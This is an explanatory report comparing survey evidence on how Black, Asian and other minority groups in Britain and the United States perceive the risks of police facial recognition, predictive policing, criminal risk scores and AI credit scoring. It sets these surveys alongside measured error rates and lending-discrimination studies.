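# Public attitudes to AI in policing and credit scoring, and whether the communities most affected see more risk

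## What the systems do, who is affected, and what surveys measure

Police forces may use software to estimate whether a face on a video matches one on file, where burglaries will happen next week, or how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Lenders use it to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay. Critics of these uses of artificial intelligence (AI) have long argued that the scrutiny and mistakes fall hardest on particular groups, especially Black people, other ethnic minorities and people on low incomes.

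In surveys, the groups most affected by these systems do not always see the most risk. Black respondents in Britain and the United States worry more than others about police facial recognition, but in credit the difference is often absent, and in one survey it was reversed. Any explanation has to start from what the systems do, because they put different people at risk in different ways.

### Police facial recognition

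According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, facial recognition software finds a face in an image, converts its features into a numerical template, and compares that template with those of images stored in a database, giving each pair a similarity score. The operator sets a threshold, and the software discards pairs that score below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the software miss more true ones.

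*Police use of facial recognition* (Home Office, 2025) describes three ways British police use the technology. In retrospective use, an investigator compares a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV or a video doorbell, with photographs that police took of people on arrest. The software returns possible matches, a trained operator examines them, and an investigating officer reviews any the operator confirms. In live use, a camera scans everyone who walks past and alerts a nearby officer if a face resembles one on a watchlist. In operator-initiated use, an officer photographs a person with a phone app to check who they are.

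Retrospective searching is the established practice. Operators in every police force can search about 19 million custody images on the Police National Database, and together they run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of a laboratory test of the search software. Live use reaches far more people and is growing. POST puts the number of faces scanned in England and Wales during 2024 at 4.6 million, and counted 13 of the 43 forces using live recognition in March 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November, describes plans for a specific law and a watchdog, and mentions £11 million to triple the number of camera vans. Operator-initiated use is still small. South Wales and Gwent police have the app, and 100 Metropolitan Police officers are now trying it in London, according to the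 civil liberties group Big Brother Watch (2026).

The United States has no comparable national count. The Government Accountability Office surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers and found that 20 owned or used facial recognition systems (*Facial Recognition Technology*, 2021). Local police departments make their own arrangements.

### Forecasts, risk scores and credit scores

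Predictive policing software uses past data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. A place-based system divides a map into small cells and ranks them by expected crime, using the dates, locations and types of recorded crimes. Commanders then send patrols to the highest-ranked cells. A person-based system ranks individuals, using records such as previous arrests. *Automated Racism* (Amnesty International UK, 2025) found that 32 UK forces had used place-based tools and 11 had used person-based ones. Some early American adopters have stopped using their systems, including Los Angeles, which dropped the place-based PredPol in 2020, and Chicago, which retired its list of people at risk of involvement in shootings at about the same time.

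The weak point of predictive policing is its reliance on police records, which show where officers recorded crime and so depend partly on where they looked for it. In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran a place-based algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although health survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Patrols sent to the targeted areas would record more drug crime there, and the algorithm would then use those records in its next forecast.

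A criminal risk score estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. Courts in New Jersey and some other American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment before trial. It uses nine facts about age, current charge, criminal record and past failures to appear in court to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, plus a flag for violence. A judge sees the result and decides on release. Probation officers in England and Wales use a broader assessment called OASys, which combines statistical predictors with an interview. Many of these tools use simple arithmetic that most people would not consider AI, though surveys commonly describe them as AI.

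Credit scoring works on the same principle but predicts loan default. A lender, or a company that sells scores to lenders, fits a model to records of past loans to separate borrowers who repaid from those who did not. The model then estimates a new applicant's probability of default, which the lender uses to decide whether to lend and how much to charge. Traditional scores draw on borrowing history. Newer ones use machine learning, which can find patterns among hundreds of variables, and some add alternative data from outside the borrowing record. Berg, Burg, Gombović and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied about 250,000 purchases at a German online retailer and found that information such as a customer's device, email provider and time of purchase predicted default at least as well as a credit bureau score. Such variables can also be unintended proxies for income or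 ethnicity.

Nearly all American consumer lending uses conventional credit scores, but it is less clear how widely lenders use AI versions. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI*, citing government reports, describes AI as increasingly common in credit underwriting but gives no share of lenders. It also points out that the notice a lender must send after refusing an application was not designed to explain a model with hundreds of inputs. Many applicants therefore cannot tell whether AI contributed to their refusal.

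### Who counts as affected

An affected community is a group on which police or lenders use a system more often than on others, or for which the system makes more mistakes. Writers often use the phrase more loosely, for anyone in a group with a history of such treatment, even if police or lenders have never used the system on them.

In South Wales in 2025, people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those whom officers chose to scan in operator-initiated scans, against about 7% of the local population. They were therefore roughly four times as likely as white people to be scanned. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) summarises the figures, which campaigners obtained from the force and the Guardian published. People from ethnic minorities were also 11% of those arrested in the area, and measured against arrests the ratio drops to about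 two and a half. Neither baseline is obviously right, since arrests may themselves reflect whom officers choose to stop. The numbers are also small, as officers scanned only 271 people in the year, about 65 of them from ethnic minorities.

There is now a good measurement of unequal error in retrospective searches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec algorithm that police use on the Police National Database. The laboratory took photographs of 401 volunteers, drawn from acting and extras agencies and from police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 real custody images, split roughly equally between Asian, Black and White men and women. In 3,914 of the searches, the database held no picture of the volunteer, so any match the software returned was false.

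At a threshold of 0.8, the software returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for White faces, 4.0% for Asian faces and 5.5% for Black faces. Within these groups, the rates differ considerably by sex.

| Group | False matches, threshold 0.8 | False matches, threshold 0.7 | True matches found, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.1% | 14.9% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 8.4% | 90.5% |
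| Asian women | 3.0% | 48.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 38.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 71.6% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 26.8% | 83.0% |

Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false match in the test but cut the share of true matches found from 99.0% to 91.9%. Police have sometimes objected to this kind of tradeoff. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to keep a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

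The exact percentages deserve some caution. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and based on the laboratory's standard error, their true rate at 0.8 could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. The photographs were also mostly sharp and well posed, unlike much CCTV. Even so, the difference between groups is far too large to be due to chance.

A false match in a retrospective search harms the person whose custody photograph is wrongly returned as a possible suspect. Who is affected depends on both the algorithm and whose faces the police search for, because most false matches share the ethnicity and sex of the face in the search. The National Physical Laboratory modelled a hypothetical case, at a threshold of 0.7, in which the searches mirrored national arrest figures. White men accounted for 69% of arrests but only 29% of false top matches. Asian men accounted for 7% of arrests and 27%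 of false top matches, and Black women for 1% of arrests and 9% of false top matches. If the searches had covered all six groups equally, Black women would have accounted for 37% of false top matches. The laboratory concluded that the mix of faces police search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias.

The laboratory did not test the human checks that come between a false match and an arrest, but police inspectors examined them in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), drawing on the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, which they should confirm by other means before acting. POST links the technology to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. A replacement algorithm, which the Home Office describes as free of bias, will reach forces only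 from 2027.

None of this automatically applies to live facial recognition, for which the Metropolitan and South Wales forces use a different algorithm. *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), from Science & Technology in Policing, covers an earlier trial of that algorithm by the same laboratory, which had better results. The Home Office reports no statistically significant differences by age, sex or ethnicity at the settings police use. According to POST, ten of the 2,077 alerts in London in 2024–25 were false. Results may differ in other forces. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), from the ICO, the data protection regulator, reports that Essex Police paused its live cameras after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. A survey that asks only about "facial recognition" does not distinguish between a system with a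 measured racial disparity and one where testers found none.

Whether a risk score treats racial groups equally depends on which errors one counts. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) examined COMPAS, a commercial score used in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the score had labelled about 45% of Black defendants higher risk, against 23% of white defendants. The vendor replied that a given score meant much the same chance of reoffending for either group. These claims can both be true. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, proved that when two groups reoffend at different recorded rates, an imperfect score cannot give its high-risk label the same predictive value in both groups and also have equal false positive and false negative rates across them.

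Different people are affected in each of these ways. Black men in England and Wales are far more likely than Black women to be arrested, but the Police National Database algorithm confused them with other people much less often at a threshold of 0.8. A Black woman who has never been arrested has no custody photograph, so she cannot be a false match in that database. A survey would normally record all of these people as "Black".

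Nearly all the surveys ask for ethnicity, and perhaps income, and treat the answer as a sign of exposure to these systems. They do so because people rarely know whether an officer has searched for their face or whether a machine-learning model priced their loan. A survey therefore almost always measures whether respondents belong to a group with a history of unequal treatment, and only indirectly whether the system has affected them.

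### Whether algorithmic lenders treat minorities worse

The evidence on lending is less settled than the evidence on facial recognition. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) separates discrimination in American mortgages from differences in credit risk. Two government-sponsored companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, guarantee many home loans against default, for a fee that depends on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Once the lender has paid that fee, it no longer bears the risk of default. Credit risk therefore cannot explain why two borrowers in the same cell of the fee table pay different interest rates.

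Black and Latino borrowers paid more. The researchers estimated the difference at over $450 million a year across the loans they studied. An earlier, 2019 version of the paper estimated that lenders who price by algorithm discriminated about 40% less than face-to-face lenders, and people still quote that figure. In the published version, however, the disparity at online "fintech" lenders was similar to the disparity at other lenders for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guaranteed, and smaller only for some loans that the Federal Housing Administration, a federal agency, insured.

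Bhutta and Hizmo (2021), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, dispute that higher rates show discrimination. They looked at federally insured loans and compared "points" as well as interest rates. Points are a sum that a borrower can pay up front in return for a lower rate. Minority borrowers paid higher rates but fewer points, and the two differences roughly cancelled out. Both teams find a gap in rates, but they disagree about whether lenders impose it or borrowers with less cash accept it in exchange for lower upfront costs.

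Later work on approvals also suggests that discrimination plays a modest role. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, found that measured risk factors explained most of the difference in refusal rates. This left one to two percentage points unexplained, some of which probably reflected risk they could not observe. Minority applicants still had lower credit scores on average, and software that received no information about race approved them less often. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Ramadorai and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, estimated that moving from older statistical models to machine learning would benefit Black and Hispanic borrowers less than others.

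On this evidence, Black Americans applying for credit have some reason to be wary of AI credit scoring, but no strong reason to think it is worse than a loan officer. But all of these studies concern mortgages. American law generally bars lenders from recording an applicant's race for most other consumer credit, so researchers know much less about loans that rely on alternative data.

### What surveys mean by risk

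Risk perception is a person's judgement of how likely and how bad a harm is. Surveys rarely ask about it directly. Some ask whether a use of AI concerns respondents or makes them uncomfortable. Others ask whether respondents think the system would treat people unfairly, oppose it, or would change their behaviour to avoid it, for instance by staying away from streets with live cameras. People answer these questions differently. For example, someone can support a system they expect to be unfair to others, or oppose one on principle while expecting no harm to themselves.

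*Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), a Home Office survey of 3,920 people in England and Wales, found that 68% of respondents chose misuse or hacking from a list of possible concerns and 20% chose bias, but only 11% opposed police use of the technology. It also found that 75% agreed the technology makes catching criminals easier. Since 75 and 68 add up to 143, at least 43% of respondents must have both agreed with that benefit and chosen misuse or hacking as a concern. A question that made these people choose between calling the technology good and calling it worrying would not capture both views.

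Some researchers ask people to rate both benefit and concern, then subtract concern from benefit to get a net benefit score. Someone who rates both equally high scores zero, and so does someone who rates both equally low. Two communities could therefore have the same average score but hold quite different views.

The perception gap is the percentage of an affected community who give the worried answer to a survey question about one system, minus the percentage of a comparison group who do, in percentage points. We can then check whether the gap differs from zero, whether it appears in policing, credit scoring or both, and whether it remains when the question changes, for example from concern to opposition.

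A table of answers by ethnicity cannot show whether exposure causes the gap. The Home Office researchers warn in *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* that other variables may better explain the differences they report. A fair test would compare people of the same ethnicity, age and income who differ in how often the system has scanned, scored or misjudged them, or would follow the same people as a police force or lender introduces a system. Exposure would be a plausible cause if worry rose with it, but if Black respondents with no contact worried as much as those with a great deal, the explanation would have to be something else they share.

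## What surveys find about police use of AI

Black respondents are more worried than others on at least some questions in nearly every survey of police facial recognition that reports results by ethnicity, but the size of the gap varies a great deal. In one American survey, Black and white respondents were 30 percentage points apart on whether police would watch Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods more closely, but three points apart on whether it was acceptable for police to scan people at protests. British Asians and Hispanic Americans are more worried than white people on some questions and keener on the technology on others.

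### Concern in Britain

The most useful British figures on concern come from *How do people feel about AI?*, a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, and the Alan Turing Institute. The institutes surveyed 3,513 UK adults between 25 October and 24 November 2024, using a probability panel, a standing group that researchers recruit at random rather than from volunteers. Of the 5,650 panel members invited, 62% took part. Most answered online, but 222 people, many with few digital skills, answered by phone.

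The researchers wanted at least 380 Black and 380 Asian respondents, far more than a sample of this size would normally contain. They reached 433 Asian respondents but only 198 Black respondents, although they invited all 353 Black members of the panel. They had chosen the survey provider best able to reach minority groups after comparing nine, so it would have been hard to recruit many more Black respondents in Britain at the time. They then weighted the whole sample to reflect the UK population.

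Respondents separately rated how beneficial and how concerning they found each of eight uses of AI. For facial recognition in policing, 91% of the public saw a benefit, the highest figure for any of the eight. But 39% were fairly or very concerned, so at least 30% of the public both saw a benefit and were concerned. Concern was higher among Black (57%) and Asian (52%) respondents.

The perception gap with the general public is 18 points for Black respondents and 13 for Asian respondents. These figures slightly understate the difference because the general public includes both groups. If Black and Asian people make up about one in eight UK adults, roughly 37% of everyone else was concerned, and the gaps are nearer 20 and 15 points. The margin of error for 198 people is about seven points either way, and somewhat more after weighting. The gap for Black respondents is too large to be explained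 by sampling error, but its true size could be from the low teens to the high twenties. The five-point difference between Black and Asian respondents could easily be due to chance.

The gaps are smaller for specific worries, which respondents ticked on a list.

| Police facial recognition | General public | Black respondents | Asian respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly or very concerned overall | 39% | 57% | 52% |
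| Mistakes could lead police to accuse innocent people | 54% | 62% | 61% |
| Police could rely on it too heavily | 57% | 66% | 58% |
| It could gather personal information and share it | 56% | 59% | 60% |

The published report has two sets of figures for false accusations. The table uses the set from the detailed findings, but the executive summary gives 66% for Black respondents and 62% for Asian respondents. A copying error seems the most likely explanation, because 66% is also the detailed figure for Black respondents who worried about overreliance. If so, the lower figures in the detailed findings are correct. The gap between Black respondents and the public is eight or 12 points, depending on which set is used, and both are smaller than the 18-point gap in overall concern.

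Among the general public, 54% ticked false accusations as a worry, but 39% said the technology concerned them, so at least 15% recognised the danger without being concerned overall. Among Black respondents, the two figures are almost the same. Black and white people in Britain seem to largely agree about what could go wrong, and to differ more in how seriously they take it. This is an inference from the pattern, because ticking a worry on a list doesn't show how strongly someone feels about it.

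In the same survey, 80% of both Black and Asian respondents thought large language models such as ChatGPT were beneficial, against 63% of the public, so a general wariness of AI would not explain the policing gap. Asian respondents were also less concerned than average about robotic care assistants (49% against 58%). Black respondents were more concerned about software that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits (71% against 59%), which, like police facial recognition, gives the state a new way to make decisions about individuals. None of these figures are adjusted for characteristics such as income and age. When the Ada Lovelace Institute controlled for such characteristics, Black respondents still had lower net benefit scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

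Two other publications repeat figures from the same survey. *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, by NatCen, the research organisation that runs the panel, lists 57%, 52% and 39% among NatCen's own findings, and the Home Office cites the 91% figure in its own survey report. Counting these as separate surveys would overstate how often researchers have found the gap.

An earlier survey provides some independent support. In July 2019, several years before live facial recognition cameras became common, the polling company YouGov questioned 4,109 adults for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Beyond face value*. It found that 46% of the public wanted a right to opt out of facial recognition, compared with 56% of people from minority ethnic groups. But the question covered facial recognition in general, including its use by companies, and the minority figure combines all Black,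 Asian and other minority respondents. There were only 236 of them, and they were under-represented, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *British public want restrictions on the use of facial recognition technology*.

### Support and opposition

Far fewer people oppose police use of facial recognition than are concerned about it. *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology*, a Home Office survey, found that 64% of respondents in England and Wales supported it and 11% opposed it. The remaining quarter were undecided or neutral. The fieldwork took place from 6 to 24 January 2025. Like the Ada Lovelace survey, it drew a random sample from a probability panel, though a smaller share of those invited took part (40%). The researchers recruited extra people from ethnic minorities and from South Wales, where police have used the technology heavily. The 3,920 respondents included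 2,960 White, 497 Asian and 207 Black people.

White respondents were significantly more likely than others to support police use of facial recognition, and Black respondents were significantly more likely to oppose it. Men, people under 35, graduates and lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents were too, but Asian respondents were not. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the written findings do not show how large they are because they give no percentages for these groups. The Home Office promised a fuller analysis, but by May 2026 its page for *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* listed no update since publication in December 2025.

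The survey is nevertheless unusual in asking about each type of facial recognition separately. Respondents read a short scenario for each one and said how acceptable it was. Two scenarios involved live facial recognition, one with police looking for suspects and the other with police looking for vulnerable people they were worried about.

| Type of use | Always or usually acceptable, all respondents | Never acceptable, all respondents | Significant differences by ethnicity |
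|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective | 81% | 1% | White respondents more likely to accept it; Asian respondents more likely to say "never" |
| Live, to find suspects | 59% | 8% | White respondents more likely to accept it; Asian respondents more likely to say "never" |
| Live, to find vulnerable people | 65% | 5% | White respondents more likely to accept it |
| Operator-initiated | 50% | 11% | White respondents more likely to accept it; ethnic minority respondents more likely to say "never" |

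White respondents were the most accepting in every scenario. They were also more likely than others to approve of live cameras in every location listed, from airports, where 81% of all respondents found them acceptable, to residential streets, where 37% did. So the difference between White and minority respondents does not depend on a particular place or type of system.

The minority group that stands out depends on the question. Black respondents were more likely to oppose facial recognition in general, but Asian respondents were more likely to call retrospective and live searches for suspects "never acceptable". This may not reflect a real difference between the two groups. There were more than twice as many Asian respondents as Black respondents, so a difference of the same size was more likely to be statistically significant for Asian respondents. The result for retrospective searches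 also rests on only about 40 respondents, the 1% of the whole sample who thought them never acceptable.

Answers of "never" are also somewhat less firm than they sound. The researchers asked the 306 people who had rejected live searches for suspects whether they would accept them for particular crimes. Of these, 54% accepted them for murder and 52% for terrorism, while only 30% still ruled them out for every offence. A gap in the share of people saying "never" therefore partly reflects differences in how people respond when the crime isn't specified.

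Operator-initiated use was the least popular type, and the only one that ethnic minority respondents as a whole were more likely to reject outright. It also gives individual officers the most discretion over whom to scan, and officers in South Wales scanned some groups more than others. It is unclear from the Home Office survey whether respondents had this in mind. A third had never heard of operator-initiated use before taking part.

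### Belief in bias and comfort with police use

In February 2025 the research agency Revealing Reality surveyed 3,216 UK adults online for the regulator, the ICO. Overall, 49% agreed that facial recognition works less well for certain groups, such as certain genders or ethnicities, and may lead to false matches for them. Black respondents were more likely to agree strongly (34%) than Asian (26%) or White (15%) respondents.

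Some of this 19-point gap between Black and White respondents arises because more White respondents gave no opinion. 34% of White respondents were unsure or preferred not to say, compared with 11% of Black respondents. Among those who expressed a view, about 38% of Black and 23% of White respondents agreed strongly, a gap of 15 points.

Laboratory tests support this belief for the algorithm that police use in retrospective searches, but not for the live one used in London and South Wales. Greater worry is therefore not necessarily exaggerated. White respondents who were unsure may have known less about the evidence or had less reason to look for it.

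Ethnic differences were much less clear when the researchers asked how comfortable people were with police using the technology. Overall, 63% were comfortable and 18% uncomfortable. The results by ethnicity and sex were:

| | Men comfortable | Women comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| White | 65% | 64% |
| Asian | 53% | 60% |
| Black | 70% | 40% |

Black men were the most comfortable group and Black women the least, a statistically significant difference. But the published sample sizes imply only about 70 Black men and 40 Black women after weighting, and the margin of error for 40 people is about 15 points either way. Roughly 60% of Black respondents overall were comfortable, only about five points below White respondents. That gap is too small to distinguish from no gap with a sample of this size.

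The high rate of false matches that the National Physical Laboratory found for Black women is unlikely to explain the low figure for them, because few respondents can have known how error rates differed between Black men and Black women. The Home Office also found that men in general were more likely than women to oppose the technology. The difference would have to appear in a larger survey before it was worth explaining.

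The ICO researchers also held focus groups, including one with Muslim women and one with people who had experience of the criminal justice system. Two of the Muslim women disagreed about biometric technology. One thought it always pointed to Muslims as terrorists, while the other called it precise and accurate. In the other group, a participant expected officers to use a phone app to photograph the same young Black and Asian men they already stop. The groups were too small to show how common these views are, but they suggest that some people see the officer as the problem and others the software.

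After reading when officers could use the phone app and on what grounds, 52% of respondents said they were more comfortable with it and 7% said they were less comfortable. The effect did not differ significantly by ethnicity, although there were too few Black respondents to detect anything but a large difference. Nor did ethnic groups differ on whether existing rules for police facial recognition were adequate.

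### London, and the most recent British polls

In national surveys, differences between ethnic groups may partly reflect where people live, since Black and Asian people are more likely than white people to live in London and other large cities. A survey of Londoners alone avoids much of this problem. In 2022–23, about four in five Londoners supported the Metropolitan Police's use of new technology, including live facial recognition, according to the London Datastore, the capital's public data site. Differences between ethnic groups were mostly small, and for Asian Londoners the difference was the reverse of that found in the national surveys.

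| Use by the Metropolitan Police | All Londoners in support | Black | Asian | Mixed | White British |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovative technologies in general | 83% | −8 | +5 | −9 | 0 |
| Live recognition to identify serious criminals | 80% | −5 | +7 | −8 | 0 |
| Live recognition to find people wanted by the courts | 82% | −2 | +6 | −9 | −1 |
| Live recognition to find people at risk to themselves | 82% | −1 | +6 | −11 | −1 |

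*The columns for ethnic groups show the difference from all Londoners, in percentage points.*

Black Londoners were eight points less supportive of new police technology in general, but only one point less supportive when the purpose was to find people at risk of harming themselves. About 75% of Black Londoners supported using the technology to identify serious criminals. People of mixed ethnicity were consistently less supportive than Black Londoners. The largest gap was for LGBT+ Londoners, whose support for using live recognition to identify serious criminals was 22 points lower than in the city as a whole.

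Several differences between the surveys may explain why Asian Londoners were more supportive than average while Asian respondents across the UK were more concerned. One survey asked about support and the other about concern. The London survey also predates the recent growth in live scanning. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that the category "Asian" obscures differences between people of, for example, Bangladeshi, Pakistani and Chinese backgrounds, and the mix in London is not the same as elsewhere. Living in London is probably not the main explanation, as the ICO found no significant regional differences in comfort.

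More recent polls add little about ethnicity. In June 2025 King's College London and the civil liberties organisation Liberty surveyed over 2,000 UK adults. POST describes the overall results as similar to the Home Office's. The summary of King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK* mentions important demographic differences in attitudes but gives no figures.

Polls from 2026 suggest that overall support has held up. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* reports that in February, 64% of 970 adults in England and Wales supported government plans for 40 more camera vans, and 17% opposed them. A van on their local high street would make 54% feel safer and 13% less safe, according to their responses. Ipsos published no ethnic breakdown, but a representative sample of 970 people contains only about 40 Black respondents, too few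 for a breakdown to be very useful.

Other 2026 surveys also found both support and unease. In January, researchers at the University of Reading found that almost 80% of 1,001 people in England and Wales were comfortable with police using facial recognition to search for people on watchlists, but only about 55% trusted police to use it responsibly. In August, Jaffer (2026) reported in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* that a majority of Londoners polled raised concerns about live facial recognition, including errors and racial bias. This does not necessarily mean Londoners have turned against the technology since 2022–23, because the national surveys show that many people who support police using it still select concerns when given a list of possible problems.

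### How the question changes the gap in the United States

The clearest evidence that the gap depends on the question comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 10,260 US adults, conducted from 1 to 7 November 2021 and reported in *How Black Americans view the use of face recognition technology by police*. Pew, a non-partisan polling organisation, recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses. It asked the same people what they expected to happen if police used facial recognition widely, which uses they found acceptable, and whether widespread police use would be good for society.

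| Answer | Black adults | Hispanic adults | White adults | Black adults more sceptical than White adults by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police would definitely monitor Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods much more often than others | 48% | 37% | 18% | 30 points |
| Police would definitely make more false arrests | 28% | 19% | 11% | 17 points |
| It would make policing fairer | 22% | 40% | 36% | 14 points |
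| Letting people without criminal records opt out would make it more acceptable | 35% | 47% | 45% | 10 points |
| Scanning people at public protests is acceptable | 60% | 57% | 63% | 3 points |

Although nearly half of Black respondents were certain that police would use the technology to watch Black and Hispanic areas more closely, their overall view of it was fairly close to that of US adults as a whole. Four in ten thought widespread use by police would be a good idea for society, compared with 46% of all adults. Three in ten thought it would be a bad idea, compared with 27% of all adults, and the rest were unsure.

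These answers are consistent. Someone may expect police to watch a neighbourhood too closely, or think they already do, and still expect the technology to solve crimes there. People answering questions about neighbourhoods or false arrests have to predict a harm, and Black Americans have more reason than white Americans to think it would happen to people like them. To judge whether the technology is good for society, people have to weigh that harm against its other effects.

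Acceptance also depends on the purpose of a search. Black adults were more willing to accept scanning at protests (60%) than at the entrance to large events such as concerts (52%), and only 26% accepted scanning people as they walk down the street. Police use of live cameras in Britain is often more like street scanning. Majorities in every group, including 74% of Black adults, said a facial recognition match is not sufficient evidence for an arrest.

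Hispanic Americans were about twice as likely as white Americans to say that police would definitely monitor minority neighbourhoods more, but also slightly more likely to think the technology would make policing fairer. Their views therefore did not always fall between those of the other two groups. Minority groups, including Asian respondents in Britain, do not necessarily share the views of Black respondents or lean the same way on every question.

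Black Americans were also less likely than Hispanic or white adults to say that any of three proposed safeguards, including the right to opt out, would make police use more acceptable. In Britain in 2019, people from ethnic minorities were more likely than others to want such a right. The two findings may be compatible, because people can want an opt-out and still doubt that having one would make the technology acceptable. The ICO found no difference between ethnic groups in how reassured people were by information about rules, but it described existing limits on one type of use, whereas Pew Research Center asked about changes that might never happen.

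The British surveys broadly fit the American pattern. In the ICO results, the shares of Black and White respondents who strongly believed that accuracy was unequal differed by 19 points, but their levels of comfort differed by only about five. In London, support among Black residents was one to eight points below average. The Ada Lovelace survey is the exception, with an 18-point gap on a general question about concern.

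One possible reason is that the Ada Lovelace researchers asked about benefits separately, so respondents could state their concern without weighing it against the benefits. A question about support or comfort invites them to weigh both. If Black respondents see more risk but also value the benefits, they would differ from other respondents much more on concern than on support. To test this, researchers would need to ask the same large group of Black respondents both kinds of question. Gaps in opposition may also look modest because few people are opposed overall. When only 11% of the public opposes something, a group can be twice as likely to oppose it and still differ by just 11 points.

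The American figures are good evidence that wording can change the size of the gap, because the same people answered all the questions in the same week. But they are five years old, so they are much weaker evidence of what Black Americans think of police facial recognition in 2026.

### Predictive policing

All of these results concern facial recognition, and they may not apply to predictive policing. The eight uses in the Ada Lovelace Institute survey did not include crime forecasting, and the Home Office and ICO surveys were about facial recognition and other biometric technology. Pew Research Center asked in 2018 about a related tool, a criminal risk score for parole decisions, but predictive policing software has a different purpose, which is to decide where to send patrols.

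The ICO asked how comfortable people were with police using facial recognition to find someone they suspected was about to commit a crime. About 65% were comfortable, compared with 82% for murder investigations. The difference suggests that people are warier when police act on a prediction than when they investigate something that has already happened. One focus group participant with experience of the criminal justice system compared live cameras to the "pre-crime division" in the film *Minority Report*. The ICO gives no results by ethnicity for this survey question.

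People seem much more accepting of surveillance directed at particular areas. In *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology*, 79% of respondents thought live cameras were always or usually acceptable in high-crime areas, compared with 36% for low-crime areas. Place-based forecasting uses essentially the same principle of targeting high-crime areas. But police records can be a poor guide to which areas have the most crime, a weakness that Lum and Isaac found in Oakland.

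The nearest ethnic comparison on this point comes from Pew's question about whether police would monitor Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods more often. The question was about facial recognition, but critics of place-based forecasting most often raise the same harm, extra surveillance of whole areas. The answers showed the largest gap in Pew's results on police facial recognition. A survey question that described place-based forecasting in those terms might well show a similar divide, while one only about whether police should focus on high-crime areas might show hardly any.

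## What surveys find about AI in credit decisions

In credit, the best-known racial difference runs in the opposite direction. In 2018, Black and Hispanic Americans were almost twice as likely as White Americans to say an automated score for judging customers would be fair. The same Black respondents, however, were the most likely to call an automated score for parole decisions unfair. Later surveys on lending have mostly found no clear difference between ethnic groups, but they asked different questions.

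### The reversed gap in 2018

The figures come from Pew Research Center's *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms*, which reports on a survey of 4,594 US adults in May and June 2018. Respondents gave their views on four uses of software to judge people: two in hiring, one in finance and one in parole.

The "personal finance score" used data from many sources about people's behavior and characteristics, including data unrelated to money. Businesses would use it to help decide whom to offer loans, special deals or other services. The parole score compared a prisoner up for parole with other people convicted of crimes, to help decide whether to release the prisoner. Respondents said whether each score would be fair to the people being scored, whether it would work, and whether it was acceptable to use.

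| | Black adults | Hispanic adults | White adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finance score would be fair to consumers | 45% | 47% | 25% |
| The parole score would not be fair to people up for parole | 61% | 38% | 49% |

On parole, Black adults were 12 percentage points more critical than White adults, but on finance they were 20 points less critical. A representative sample of this size would include roughly 500 Black adults, which implies a margin of error of four or five points, and somewhat more after weighting. The 20-point gap is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

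The gap reversed largely because White adults were far more critical of the finance score than of the parole score, so it is an overstatement to say, as people often do, that the result shows Black Americans trusting AI in finance. If nearly everyone who did not call the finance score fair called it unfair, about 55% of Black adults, 53% of Hispanic adults and 75% of White adults thought it unfair. Black adults were almost as critical of the finance score as of the parole score, which 61% of them thought unfair, compared with 49% of White adults.

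Hispanic adults were less critical than White adults of both the finance score (by 22 points) and the parole score (by 11 points). A generally more favourable view of automated decisions could explain their answers, but not those of Black adults, who were less critical than White adults of one score and more critical of the other.

The finance scenario was also only loosely about credit. It covered special offers as well as loans, so some respondents may have been thinking of a shop discount and others of a mortgage. It also described a much broader use of personal data than conventional credit scoring involves. 68% of adults thought it unacceptable for companies to use the finance score, compared with 56% for the parole score.

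Pew Research Center asked people who found the finance score unacceptable to explain why in their own words. Of these opponents, 26% said that it violated privacy, a fifth said that online data did not represent a person accurately, and 15% (about one in ten of all adults) mentioned unfairness or discrimination. A smaller share of those who objected to the parole score, 9%, mentioned bias or profiling. Opponents of that score were more likely to say that every case is different or that people can change.

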